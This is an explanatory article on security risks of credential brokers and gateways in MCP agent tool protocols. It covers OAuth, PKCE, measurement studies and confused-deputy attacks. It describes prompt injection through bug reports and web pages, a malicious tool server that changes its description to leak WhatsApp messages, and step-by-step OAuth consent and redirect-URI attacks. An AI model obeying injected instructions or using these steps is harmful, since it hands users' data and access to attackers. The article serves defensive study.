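# Security risks of credential brokers in AI agent tool protocols

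## AI agents, tool servers and credential brokers

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step of a task and other software carries it out. Many steps involve outside services, as when the agent looks up a customer in a database, opens a file in a code repository or sends an email. These services require a password, key or token, so someone must decide where to store these secrets and which program presents them. A credential broker is any component that holds credentials and uses them on behalf of agents or users. With a broker, the agent doesn't have to hold the secrets itself, but an attacker has a single place to look for them.

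Agents commonly reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. Previously, developers wrote a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application with a service, but with a shared protocol, each application and each service needs only one. The US National Security Agency (NSA) guidance document *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes MCP as the de facto standard for linking AI services. The announcement of the protocol's July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main software libraries. Automated builds probably account for many of these, so the figure is a better guide to activity than to the number of developers.

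### One tool call, from the model and back

The host is the AI application the user runs, such as a chat program or code editor. It creates one client for each tool server, and the client communicates with that server using the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A tool server, also called an MCP server, is a program that offers tools to an agent. These tools are functions such as searching a repository or querying a database. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a design in which the host keeps the full conversation and each server receives only the context it needs.

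Suppose Alice, who works for a software company, asks her assistant which bugs remain open in the billing code. Before she types anything, the host's clients have already requested a list of tools from each tool server. Each server has returned a name, a plain-language description and an input schema for every tool. The schema formally specifies which arguments the tool accepts. The host merges these lists and gives them to the model with Alice's question.

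The model cannot contact anything itself. It only produces text, in this case a structured request to call the tool `list_issues` with the repository `billing` as its argument. The host extracts the request from the model's output, finds the client connected to the right server, and may show Alice a confirmation prompt before forwarding the request. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call, so whether Alice sees a prompt depends on the host.

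The client then sends the tool server a message in JSON-RPC 2.0, a general format for asking another program to run a function:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "list_issues",
    "arguments": { "repository": "billing" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
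    }
  }
}
```

The `jsonrpc` field gives the version of the format. The client chooses the `id`, and the server copies it into the reply so that the client can match replies to requests when several calls are in progress. `method` names the operation, and `params` holds the tool's name and the arguments, which must fit the schema that the server supplied earlier. The `_meta` block carries the protocol revision and the optional features that the client supports. The July 2026 revision, which made every request self-contained, requires both entries.

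On receiving the message, the tool server checks the arguments and makes a request of its own to the repository service, through whatever programming interface (API) that service offers. This second leg lies outside MCP. It is here that the server presents a credential the repository service will accept, and the service judges the request by that credential, with no knowledge of Alice's question or of how the model arrived at the call. The list of bugs comes back, and the server wraps it in a reply:

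```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Two open issues: #41, #58" }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

A `resultType` of `complete` means the call is finished; a server that needs more information from the user returns `input_required`. `content` holds the tool's output, and `isError` shows whether the tool failed. The client passes the result to the host, which adds the text to the conversation, and the model uses it to answer Alice. If the tool also returns the text of the bug reports, whoever wrote them has added text to the model's input without connecting to any part of the system.

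Neither message contains a password, a token or anything else that proves who sent it. Clients normally add a self-reported name and version to `_meta`, but Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) advises against relying on these for security decisions. Proof of identity has to come from the channel that carries the message.

### The two transports

MCP defines two standard channels, or transports. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies the stdio transport, in which the client starts the tool server as a program on the same machine and writes messages to the server's standard input, one per line. The server replies on its standard output. The messages don't cross a network, and the server typically has a single client. The server takes its credentials from its environment, usually from environment variables, which are named values a program receives at launch.

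This is convenient for a developer with a laptop, but adding a stdio server means running someone else's program. Unless the host confines it, the program runs with the same privileges as the client that launched it, which may include access to the user's files and saved keys. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore requires a client that offers one-click installation to show the exact command and get the user's approval before running it.

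Under Streamable HTTP, the tool server runs independently, often on another company's machines, and serves many clients. The client sends each message as a separate web request to one address. The server answers with either a single JSON object or a stream that can carry progress reports before the final result. The client sends the caller's credential in the request's headers, separate from the message. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* lists bearer tokens, API keys and custom headers among the options.

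A client that uses Streamable HTTP does not have to launch a program, which reduces the risk of starting a hostile one, but the server now has to tell its callers apart. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) recommends authentication on all connections, again as a "should", and the NSA reported in May 2026 that many MCP implementations omit authentication entirely. If a server on someone's laptop listens on every network interface, other machines on the same network may be able to call it. A hostile web page can also reach the server through the user's browser by DNS rebinding, in which the attacker makes the page's domain name point to the laptop. Servers must check the `Origin` header, in which the browser records the site behind a request, and local servers should accept connections only from their own machine.

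### Keys, tokens and the programs that hold them

Alice's question required a credential on the second leg, between the tool server and the repository service. If the tool server is remote, the question normally also requires one on the first leg, between her client and the tool server. These are different secrets for different services, and much of a broker's security depends on keeping them separate.

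An API key is a string that a service issues to an account or a program and that often stays valid until somebody revokes it. An access token is a string that lets its bearer call a service, usually for a limited time and purpose. An authorization server issues the token after signing the user in and asking for consent, in most cases under OAuth, the common standard for delegated access. A stolen token that expires within an hour does less harm than a stolen key that stays valid because everyone has forgotten it. Until it expires, though, an ordinary token works for anyone who holds it, as do API keys and database passwords.

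The quickest arrangement is to give every agent its own long-lived credentials. Brennenstuhl (2026), in *What I Learned Building an Identity Broker With Coding Agents*, explains why this fails once several people share an agent. The agent can do for all of them whatever any one of them is allowed to do, and its actions can no longer be traced to a particular person. An attacker who deceives the agent may also obtain the credentials it holds. Kumar, Wang and Manoharan (2026), in *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication*, describe the same problem in a large organisation, where teams built dozens of tool servers within months. Some servers had no authentication, some used one API key for all callers, and a few had full OAuth. When an employee left, somebody had to contact every team to withdraw access.

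The brokers that address this problem take five main forms, which products often combine. The smallest is a local sign-in relay, a program on the user's computer that sits between the host and a remote tool server. It opens the browser so the user can sign in, stores the resulting token and attaches it to later messages. This lets a host that supports only stdio use a server that requires a web sign-in.

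An organisation's gateway forwards requests to several tool servers. Alice's host connects to it as if it were a single tool server with a long list of tools, and the gateway connects to the servers as a client. In the system that Kumar and colleagues run in production, users sign in to the gateway, which works out the right credential for each server. For some servers, administrators load an API key into the gateway in advance. The gateway adds the key when it forwards a call, and the caller never sees it.

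A hosted platform runs tool servers for many unrelated customers on its own machines, and may also hold their credentials. Manufact, for example, hosts thousands of tool servers, according to its chief technology officer in the Model Context Protocol announcement. If such a platform fails to keep users' data separate, it can expose one company's data to another, whereas the same failure in a private gateway exposes data to a colleague.

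A vault stores secrets and adds them to outgoing requests at the last moment. The open-source Agentic Identity Broker, which Brennenstuhl built with Magnus Jungsbluth, splits this work between a broker and a gateway. The broker stores encrypted tokens for services such as GitHub and Google, and on each tool call the gateway exchanges the agent's own token for the matching service token. The agent never receives the service token, so it cannot leak it. It can still misuse the token through the gateway, within the permissions the user has granted.

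An ordinary tool server is also a broker if it keeps its own credential store. The store may be a single repository token in an environment variable, or a database with a token for every user who has ever signed in.

All these forms are attractive partly because they reduce either the number of stored credentials or the number of places that hold them. If 50 employees have agents that use 12 services, and each agent holds its own secrets, up to 600 copies sit on laptops and in configuration files. A gateway with one credential per service holds 12. A gateway that keeps a separate token for each employee still holds 600, but in one store that one team maintains. An administrator can cut off a departing employee at the gateway, or replace a leaked credential once, without updating 50 laptops. The gateway can also keep a single log of who called which tool, so investigators don't have to reconcile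 incompatible logs from a dozen systems. Brennenstuhl and Kumar's group built the systems they describe and would be expected to favor the approach, but the argument from fewer copies does not depend on their word.

Storing credentials in one gateway also helps attackers, because a single successful break-in yields all 12, or all 600. Since the gateway also controls who may use each credential and writes the log, an intruder who takes it over may be able to grant access and then erase the record. Requests and results also pass through the gateway, so the intruder could see customer data that someone who only stole credentials would not have seen.

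### A gateway with two users, and its attackers

Alice's company runs a gateway of this kind. It holds one repository token, which can read and change every repository, and one database password, which opens every table. Alice is allowed full use of both, while Bob, a contractor, may only read the documentation repository. The repository service and the database receive every request under the gateway's credentials, whoever started it, so they cannot distinguish Bob's requests from Alice's, and only the gateway can enforce Bob's limits.

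Kumar and colleagues say the subtle case in their own system is the one in which a human user is present but the call runs under a shared service account. Their gateway checks that the user may use the account before it attaches the credential. A gateway that skips this check becomes a confused deputy, a program that someone induces to use its authority on their behalf when they lack that authority themselves.

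Four attackers threaten Alice's company, and they start from different positions.

The operator of a malicious tool server gains access when somebody connects the gateway, or Alice's host, to that server. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, describes developers who publish deceptive servers or alter a tool's definition after people have installed it. A tampered update can also make an honest developer's server malicious. The NSA recounts a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server to a client that also used a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation, then switched after its second use to one that led the client to expose WhatsApp messages.

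An attacker with no connection to the company's systems can put instructions in a bug report, email or web page that the agent reads. This attack, called prompt injection, works if the model follows the instructions. The resulting tool calls arrive at the gateway under Alice's name and with her rights.

A low-privilege attacker signs in to the gateway normally with a valid account and tries to reach resources that only Alice may access. This attacker may be Bob or a thief with Bob's laptop. A stranger on the network has no account and can only send messages to the gateway's address. If the gateway authenticates every request, the stranger has to find a flaw in the code that runs before or during sign-in, or obtain someone else's credential.

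### Remote code execution, CVE numbers and CVSS scores

Remote code execution lets an attacker run commands of their choice on another machine. At a broker, it can do more damage than bypassing a permission check. If Bob bypasses a check, he gets what one tool returns, and the gateway may log the call. Running commands as the gateway lets him read its memory, files and environment variables and copy the repository token and the database password. He can then use these credentials from any machine that can reach those services until somebody replaces them.

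Publicly catalogued flaws carry a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, made up of a year and a serial number, so that vendors, researchers and administrators can refer to the same flaw. The NSA cites the example of CVE-2025-49596 in MCP Inspector, a program developers use to test tool servers. The program accepted input without verifying it, so an attacker could trigger remote code execution with crafted messages. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw.

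A Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. The base score, which usually appears beside the CVE number, depends on a fixed set of questions, including whether the attacker can reach the flaw over a network, needs an account or must get a user to do something, and how much a successful attack would damage the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The base score does not reflect what a particular machine holds, so a flaw gets the same score on a test machine with no secrets as on the gateway that holds the company's repository token and database password. It also does not measure how likely an attack is.

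## How a client obtains permission to call a tool server

The messages in Alice's tool call did not prove who had sent them. Over Streamable HTTP, the proof is usually an access token in the request's headers, and MCP's authorization rules describe how a client gets one. The rules are a subset of OAuth 2.1, a revision of the OAuth standard. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), which defines OAuth 2.1, was still a draft in September 2026.

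Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* allows a developer to run a tool server without authorization. It recommends but does not require the standard flow for servers that clients reach over the web. Servers that use the stdio transport should take their credentials from their environment instead of following the flow, so if Alice runs a repository server over stdio on her laptop, she never sees a sign-in page for it.

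### From a refused request to a sign-in service

In OAuth, a resource server is a service that accepts tokens. In MCP, the tool server is the resource server, and the company that runs it may also run the authorization server.

Suppose Alice's client connects for the first time to her company's gateway, at `https://mcp.example.com`. To the client, the gateway is a tool server like any other. The client has no token yet, so the gateway refuses the request with the standard web error 401:

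```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  scope="issues:read",
  resource_metadata="https://mcp.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource"
```

The refusal prevents clients without permission from using the tools, and its header contains instructions for obtaining permission. `scope` lists the permissions that the request needs, here the right to read bug reports. The client should request only these, so that anyone who steals the token cannot use it to change anything.

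`resource_metadata` is the address of a document, the protected resource metadata, in which the gateway lists the authorization servers it works with. If the header lacks this address, the client tries standard locations on the gateway's site, following Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026). The document also gives the address of the server it describes. A client that found the document through the header must discard it if that address differs from the one it contacted, as the API gateway vendor Zuplo explains in its glossary. Without this check, a hostile server could present the gateway's metadata, and the client would then request a token for the gateway and send it to the hostile server.

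The client next chooses an authorization server from the list and fetches its metadata, which gives the addresses of its sign-in page and token service. Each authorization server has a web address, called its issuer, that identifies it. The issuer in the metadata must be identical to the one the client used to find the metadata. If metadata from `attacker.example` gives `honest.example` as its issuer, the client must reject it, which prevents an attacker from impersonating an honest server. The check offers no protection if a malicious tool server lists an authorization server that its operator controls.

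### Identifying the client

Each request for access includes a client ID, which identifies the program making the request, and a redirect URI, the address to which Alice's browser returns with the result after she signs in. If the authorization server accepted any redirect URI, an attacker could send Alice a link to the genuine sign-in page and have the result delivered to the attacker's own site. The server must therefore check that the redirect URI exactly matches one registered for that client.

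Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) gives an order of preference for obtaining a client ID. If the client has an ID that its developer arranged in advance, it should use that. Otherwise it should use a Client ID Metadata Document, a description of the client that its developer publishes on the web. If the authorization server does not support these documents, the client can fall back on Dynamic Client Registration, in which it submits its own details and immediately receives a new ID. As a last resort, it asks the user to enter the information.

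With a metadata document, the client ID is the web address of the document itself. The three required entries look like this:

```json
{
  "client_name": "Desktop Assistant",
  "client_id": "https://app.example.com/oauth/client-metadata.json",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"]
}
```

The authorization server fetches the document, checks that `client_id` matches the document's address exactly, and accepts only the redirect URIs on the list. An attacker who does not control `app.example.com` cannot add a site to that list. Fetching the document is itself risky because an unknown party chooses the address. Model Context Protocol warns that a malicious client could make the authorization server send requests to private administration pages on the server's own network, an attack known as server-side request forgery.

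The redirect URI in the example begins with `127.0.0.1`, which means "this computer". Desktop programs often use such an address because they have no website for the browser to return to. A malicious program on Alice's laptop could present the same client ID and wait for the result at the same address. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) states that metadata documents alone cannot prevent this. Authorization servers must show the user the hostname of the redirect URI, and should add a warning if a client has only local redirect URIs.

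### Consent and the authorization code

The client now opens Alice's browser at the authorization server's sign-in page. The address carries the details of the request, shown here on separate lines and without the usual web encoding:

```text
https://auth.example.com/authorize
  ?response_type=code
  &client_id=https://app.example.com/oauth/client-metadata.json
  &redirect_uri=http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback
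  &scope=issues:read
  &resource=https://mcp.example.com
  &state=k3v9x2q7
  &code_challenge=E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM
  &code_challenge_method=S256
```

Alice enters her password on the authorization server's own page, so neither the client nor the gateway receives it. A consent page then shows which program is requesting access, and she approves or refuses. At this point she can notice if the program is unfamiliar or if the result is about to be sent somewhere unexpected.

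If Alice approves, the authorization server sends her browser back to the redirect URI with an authorization code, a string that the client can exchange once for an access token. The browser also returns the `state` value, which the client should have chosen at random. The client should discard any response in which this value is missing or different, which prevents an attacker from making Alice's client accept the result of another sign-in. If the response names its issuer, the client must also compare that name with the one it recorded earlier, to avoid confusing two authorization servers.

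The authorization server doesn't put the access token in the redirect because other programs may read what passes through the browser. In *Proof Key for Code Exchange by OAuth Public Clients* (2015), Sakimura, Bradley and Agarwal describe an attack on phones. A malicious app registers to handle the same type of address as a legitimate app, and the operating system delivers the authorization code to the malicious app. They report that attackers had already used this method. A password built into the legitimate app would not have prevented this, since anyone can download the app and extract the password.

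### Proof of possession of the code verifier

Sakimura and colleagues specified Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE) as the remedy. The client generates a new secret, called the code verifier, for each sign-in. It first sends the code challenge, a value calculated from the verifier, and reveals the verifier only when it exchanges the authorization code for a token.

In a simplified example, the client picks 4271 as its verifier, squares it to get 18,241,441, and keeps the last four digits, 1441, as the challenge. It sends 1441 with the sign-in request. The authorization server stores 1441 with the authorization code it issues to Alice's browser. To redeem the code, the client sends it along with 4271. The server repeats the calculation, gets 1441, and issues the token.

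A malicious program that intercepts the code cannot redeem it without the verifier. If the program also saw the opening request, it might submit the challenge, 1441, as the verifier. The server would square 1441 to get 2,076,481, compare the last four digits, 6481, with the stored challenge, and refuse the request.

An attacker could break the toy version by trying every four-digit number. Real PKCE uses a verifier of 43 to 128 characters, which the client should generate from at least 32 random bytes, and replaces the squaring with the hash function SHA-256:

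```text
code_challenge = BASE64URL(SHA256(code_verifier))
```

Nobody knows a practical way to recover such a verifier from its hash. This method is called S256. The standard also has a method called `plain`, in which the challenge is the verifier itself. It stops a thief who sees only the response, but anyone who sees the opening request has the secret. `plain` is the default if a client sends a challenge without naming a method. MCP clients must use S256 if they are technically able to. They must also check the authorization server's metadata for a list of PKCE methods and refuse to continue if the list is missing.

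PKCE proves that the program finishing a sign-in is the one that started it, so it doesn't protect Alice if an attacker started it. An attacker who writes the sign-in link and persuades her to click it can also choose the verifier. Her protection then depends on the checks on the client ID and redirect URI, and on what the consent page shows her.

### The token and its audience

To exchange the code for a token, the client sends the authorization server the code, the verifier and, again, the `resource` parameter with the gateway's address. An authorization server that supports this parameter, known as a resource indicator, issues a token whose audience is the gateway. The client then attaches the token to every request in the `Authorization` header. It must never put the token in a web address, where logs and browser histories could record it.

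The gateway must check that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it specifically for the gateway. Suppose Bob runs a small tool server for meeting notes that relies on the same authorization server. When Alice connects to Bob's server, it receives a token that identifies her. If the gateway accepted any valid token from that authorization server, Bob could send Alice's token to the gateway and act with her rights. The audience check prevents this because the token lists the notes server, not the gateway, as its intended recipient.

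This protection depends on the authorization server as well as on the client and the gateway. Clients must send the `resource` parameter even to authorization servers that ignore it, which may issue tokens with no audience entry. The tool server must then reject the token unless it can verify by other means that the token is meant for it. For the same reason, the gateway must not forward Alice's token to the repository service, a practice called token passthrough. The gateway needs a separate credential to call that service.

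If Alice later asks her assistant to close a bug, her read-only token isn't enough. The gateway should return error 403 and list the missing permission, and the client should send her back to the consent page to request the old and new permissions together. This lets her start with a narrow token and add permissions only when a task requires them.

Authorization servers should also keep access tokens short-lived. They may issue a refresh token, which the client exchanges for a new access token without another sign-in. If the client cannot store a secret securely, as with desktop programs, the server must replace the refresh token each time the client uses it, which shortens the time a stolen copy remains usable.

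At the end of the flow, the gateway has reliable evidence of whether a request comes from Alice or Bob. It must still apply its own rules about what each may do with the shared repository token.

### How the rules developed

The first revision of MCP, dated 5 November 2024, left authentication and authorization out of the core specification and let clients and servers negotiate their own methods (Model Context Protocol, 2024). The latest revision, dated 28 July 2026, is the fifth (Anthropic, *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026).

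The revisions use MUST for a requirement, SHOULD for a recommendation and MAY for an option. The second, Model Context Protocol (2025), appeared on 26 March 2025 and adopted OAuth 2.1 for developers who chose to offer authorization. It required PKCE for all clients. It allowed a separate authorization server, but in its worked example the tool server also handled authorization, and clients looked for the authorization server at the tool server's own web address. A developer who followed the example had to build sign-in and token issuance into every tool server. If the server also let users sign in through an outside service, it had to store that service's tokens and track which of its own tokens corresponded to each one.

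The Model Context Protocol revision of 18 June 2025 separated the role of tool server from that of authorization server. The protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) classifies tool servers as resource servers and introduces a metadata document that clients use to find the authorization server. Parecki (2025), an OAuth specialist who took part in the work, wrote that tool servers no longer had to issue tokens or handle user authentication. A company could connect its tool servers to an existing sign-in service and maintain the most sensitive code in one place.

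The same revision required clients to use resource indicators, to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. Once tool servers could direct clients to any authorization server, a hostile tool server could direct them to the one belonging to Alice's company. With a resource indicator, the client requests a token specifically for the hostile server's address, so the gateway would refuse it.

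#### The retreat from Dynamic Client Registration

OAuth was first used between services whose developers knew one another or could at least fill in a registration form. But the March 2025 revision of MCP recommended Dynamic Client Registration, on the grounds that a client's developer cannot know every tool server in advance and that manual registration would discourage users.

The convenience created problems for whoever ran the authorization server. GitLab's *Implement Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD) for MCP Authorization (SEP-991)*, a proposal to change the company's own MCP sign-in, says that the server must manage databases that grow without limit, handle expired entries and trust details that clients assert about themselves. An anonymous program can therefore register under any name.

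Client ID Metadata Documents remove the need for a registration database. They became a recommended method in the November 2025 revision, and Dynamic Client Registration became optional, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025). The proposal behind the change, published by Model Context Protocol, bases trust in a client on its web domain. An authorization server can accept clients from any domain or only from domains on an approved list.

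An attacker can also publish a metadata document, with a familiar product name and a redirect URI on the attacker's own site. An authorization server that accepts every domain would process the request. This is still an improvement, because the client ID now contains a domain the attacker controls. An administrator can block that domain, and a user may notice it if the consent page displays it. Accepting only domains on the approved list gives stronger protection but loses some of the openness that made Dynamic Client Registration attractive.

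The July 2026 revision deprecated Dynamic Client Registration. It still works with older authorization servers, but according to the Model Context Protocol announcement, a future version will remove it. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires at least twelve months between deprecation and removal, so developers can rely on it until at least July 2027. Its replacement, Parecki and Smith's *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (2026), was still a draft in July 2026.

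#### Credentials tied to their issuer

The July 2026 revision also specified how clients must store the credentials they receive at registration, which may include a secret. If a client stored them under the tool server's address, it would send the secret to a new authorization server whenever the tool server's metadata changed to point there, through a legitimate move or an attack.

Clients must now store these credentials under the issuer that supplied them and must never use them with another issuer. When the authorization server changes, the client has no matching credentials and must register again. If a developer set up the credentials manually, the client should report an error instead. A client that identifies itself with a metadata document can use the same ID with every authorization server, because the ID is a public web address.

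Tabata (2026) argues in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the July changes contain no fundamentally new ideas and mostly clarify how established OAuth practice applies to MCP. This helps companies with experienced identity teams, but many tool servers come from developers who have never run an authorization server. New rules also spread slowly. In January 2026, Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed* (2026) described the June 2025 revision as more widely implemented than its successor.

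### What researchers found on real servers

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, examined how deployed servers handle authentication. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index machines connected to the internet, for text typical of MCP and found 28,715 distinct addresses. They sent each one an MCP opening message and kept the 7,973 that returned a valid reply. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found only one that was not an MCP server.

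Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools with no authentication, 2,312 relied on fixed tokens or API keys, and 2,428 used OAuth. The first figure is consistent with the NSA's observation that many implementations omit authentication, but the risk from an open server depends on the tools and data it exposes. Most of the open servers that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One was a company's customer database meant for internal use. Anyone who could connect to it could query more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. This exposure is recorded as CVE-2025-61510.

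For the detailed tests, the group needed servers on which it could register a client automatically, so it began with the 1,118 OAuth servers that advertised Dynamic Client Registration. It removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that turned out to need no authentication, 7 that skipped user interaction, and 573 that it could not test, including 316 behind strict enterprise access controls. That left 119 servers, 81 of which also signed in to an outside service on the user's behalf, making them credential brokers.

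The researchers connected VS Code Copilot, a coding assistant, to each server and recorded the traffic with Burp Suite, a tool for inspecting and altering web requests. Their software checked the recorded sign-ins for missing protections, then sent altered requests, for example with an invented client ID, a different redirect URI or no PKCE challenge. They used their own accounts and stopped before any step that would have touched another person's data. The software raised 379 alerts, of which they confirmed 325 by hand. All 119 servers had at least one flaw.

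| What the server did wrong | Servers out of 119 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Let anonymous clients register any redirect URI | 114 | 95.8% |
| Accepted sign-ins without PKCE, or with the `plain` method | 81 | 68.1% |
| Did not show the redirect URI on the consent page | 72 | 60.5% |
| Accepted a redirect URI that differed from the registered one | 28 | 23.5% |
| Accepted a client ID that nobody had registered | 12 | 10.1% |
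| Required PKCE from the client but did not use it with the outside service | 12 | 10.1% |
| Passed a redirect URI through the browser without protecting it from changes | 7 | 5.9% |
| Accepted the same authorization code more than once | 6 | 5.0% |
| Used a missing or predictable `state` value | 3 | 2.5% |

The rows add up to 335, ten more than the total Zhou and colleagues report. This difference is too small to affect the overall findings.

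To exploit the most common flaw, an attacker registers a client whose redirect URI is on the attacker's own site, then sends Alice a link to the genuine sign-in page. If she approves, her authorization code goes to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token. PKCE does not prevent this, because the attacker started the sign-in and has the verifier. The group found this flaw in a server that gives coding assistants access to application error data, and obtained CVE-2026-26390 for it.

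Dynamic Client Registration is also meant to let unknown clients register without prior arrangement. Accepting any redirect URI, as 114 of the 119 servers (95.8%) did, therefore reflects the mechanism's design as much as developers' carelessness. Every server in the sample supported the mechanism, so it is less surprising that all 119 had a flaw. The danger increases when users can't see where their authorization code is being sent. Since 72 servers did not display the redirect URI, at least 67 must have both accepted any URI and failed to display it.

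The PKCE result needs a similar qualification. The 2015 standard lets authorization servers accept older clients that don't use PKCE, and a server that does so can still protect a client that sends a proper challenge, as long as it checks the answer. Users are most at risk when their client omits PKCE. Zhou and colleagues describe a document-editing server, the subject of CVE-2025-69898, that accepted both an altered redirect URI and a request without PKCE, and they attribute the resulting account takeover to the combination. Exact matching of the redirect URI would have prevented the takeover, but requiring PKCE alone probably would not have, because an attacker who writes the whole link could have supplied their own challenge.

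The unprotected redirect URIs in the table occurred on servers that send users to a second sign-in at an outside service. To remember where to return the user afterwards, these servers wrote the client's redirect URI into the `state` value, which travels through the browser. On a database-management server, an attacker could alter that value and receive the victim's authorization code. The researchers recommend keeping the URI on the server and putting only a random reference to it in `state`.

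Ordinary OAuth services have many of the same problems. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study, OAuch, which found that 97 of 100 providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. In the same study, attempts to weaken PKCE succeeded against 43% of the providers that supported it. The two studies' samples differ too much to compare these figures directly with the 68.1%, but the OAuch results suggest that MCP is not solely to blame.

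The 119 servers are about 5% of the OAuth servers the group found. The selection left out servers without Dynamic Client Registration and those behind enterprise access controls, which are probably better defended. The search engines also miss machines behind firewalls, where a private gateway like the one at Alice's company would normally sit. Of all 2,428 OAuth servers, 46% advertised Dynamic Client Registration. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers often default to it, but they base this on 1,118 servers they had selected for advertising it. The tests also predate the July 2026 revision.

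The 40.55% without authentication comes from a much larger sample, but that sample consists of network addresses. The group found 387 duplicates among the 1,118 servers it examined more closely, so some services probably appear in the larger sample several times.

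## How one credential comes to act for many callers

The gateway at Alice's company now distinguishes Alice from Bob, but it still uses one repository token for both. This kind of problem is older than AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

### The compiler and the billing file

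Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded which language features people used, in a statistics file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. The directory also held the billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

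Hardy attributes the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority. Tymshare allowed it to write statistics and the user allowed it to write debugging output, but it could not specify which permission it was using when it opened a file. Checking for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and banning the whole directory would have blocked people with legitimate access. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its own authority and the user's, but some programs needed more than two sources of authority.

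Hardy's preferred remedy is a capability, a reference that identifies a file and authorizes its holder to use it. Users would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A user who could not write to the billing file would have no such capability to give.

### Bob's request and the gateway's token

Suppose Bob, who may read only the documentation repository, requests a file from the billing repository through the gateway. If the gateway checks only that Bob has signed in, it attaches the shared repository token and forwards the request. The repository service receives only the gateway's token, which grants access to every repository, so it returns the file.

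*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the situation formally. Let R be the set of all pairs in which the first member may access the second. An agent that accesses a target on a user's behalf is a confused deputy when

```text
(user, target) is not in R, but (agent, target) is in R
```

In the paper's example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent uses its administrative access to answer. In Bob's case, the target is the billing repository and the gateway takes the agent's place.

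The gateway can check Bob's rights before it uses the token, but it has to check the arguments as well as the tool. If Bob may call `read_file` and the gateway ignores which repository he names, he can read every repository the token can access.

### The consent attack on proxy servers

A stranger with no account can also use a gateway's authority by exploiting a user's earlier consent. Suppose the gateway offers tools for an outside calendar service that has its own authorization server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) term for such a gateway is "MCP proxy server". The gateway acts as the authorization server for Alice's client and as a client of the calendar service.

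Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* explains why companies build such proxies. Only 27 (4%) of the 660 authorization servers Obsidian tested supported Dynamic Client Registration, so an unknown MCP client usually cannot register directly with the outside service. A proxy avoids this problem by registering with the outside service once, by hand, and letting MCP clients register with the proxy instead.

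According to Model Context Protocol's guidance, the attack requires four conditions:

- The proxy uses one fixed client ID with the outside service, whichever MCP client made the request.
- MCP clients can register freely with the proxy.
- The outside service stores a cookie in the user's browser to remember that the user approved the proxy's client ID.
- The proxy does not ask for the user's consent to each new MCP client before sending the browser to the outside service.

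The attack then runs as follows:

1. Alice connects her own assistant and approves the gateway on the calendar service's consent page. The calendar service sets its cookie.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the gateway, using a redirect URI on the attacker's site, and sends Alice a link that starts a sign-in for that client.
3. Alice clicks the link. Her browser arrives at the calendar service with the gateway's client ID and the cookie, so the service skips the consent page and returns an authorization code to the gateway.
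4. The gateway exchanges this code for a calendar token, which it keeps. It then creates an authorization code of its own and sends it to the attacker's redirect URI.
5. The attacker exchanges that code for an access token to the gateway and uses the calendar tools as Alice.

The calendar token never leaves the gateway. PKCE and exact matching of the redirect URI don't prevent the attack, because the attacker started the sign-in and registered that URI.

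To fix this, the gateway must show its own consent page before it sends the browser to the calendar service. It must keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check that list at every sign-in. The consent page must show the client's name, the permissions the client requests and the redirect URI. The gateway must also prevent other sites from embedding the page, because an attacker could use embedding to disguise the approval button.

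The specification requires this consent for each dynamically registered client. The danger will remain after dynamic registration ends, because an attacker can instead use a client metadata document at any gateway that accepts every domain.

#### The fault in deployed servers

Obsidian Security found vulnerabilities of this type in tool servers run by several well-known organizations. It reported them in July and August 2025, and the vendors fixed them in late September. In November, MCP's security guidance gained explicit advice on the problem. Obsidian does not say how many servers it examined for the flaw, so its findings show that the attack worked on real services but not how common the flaw was.

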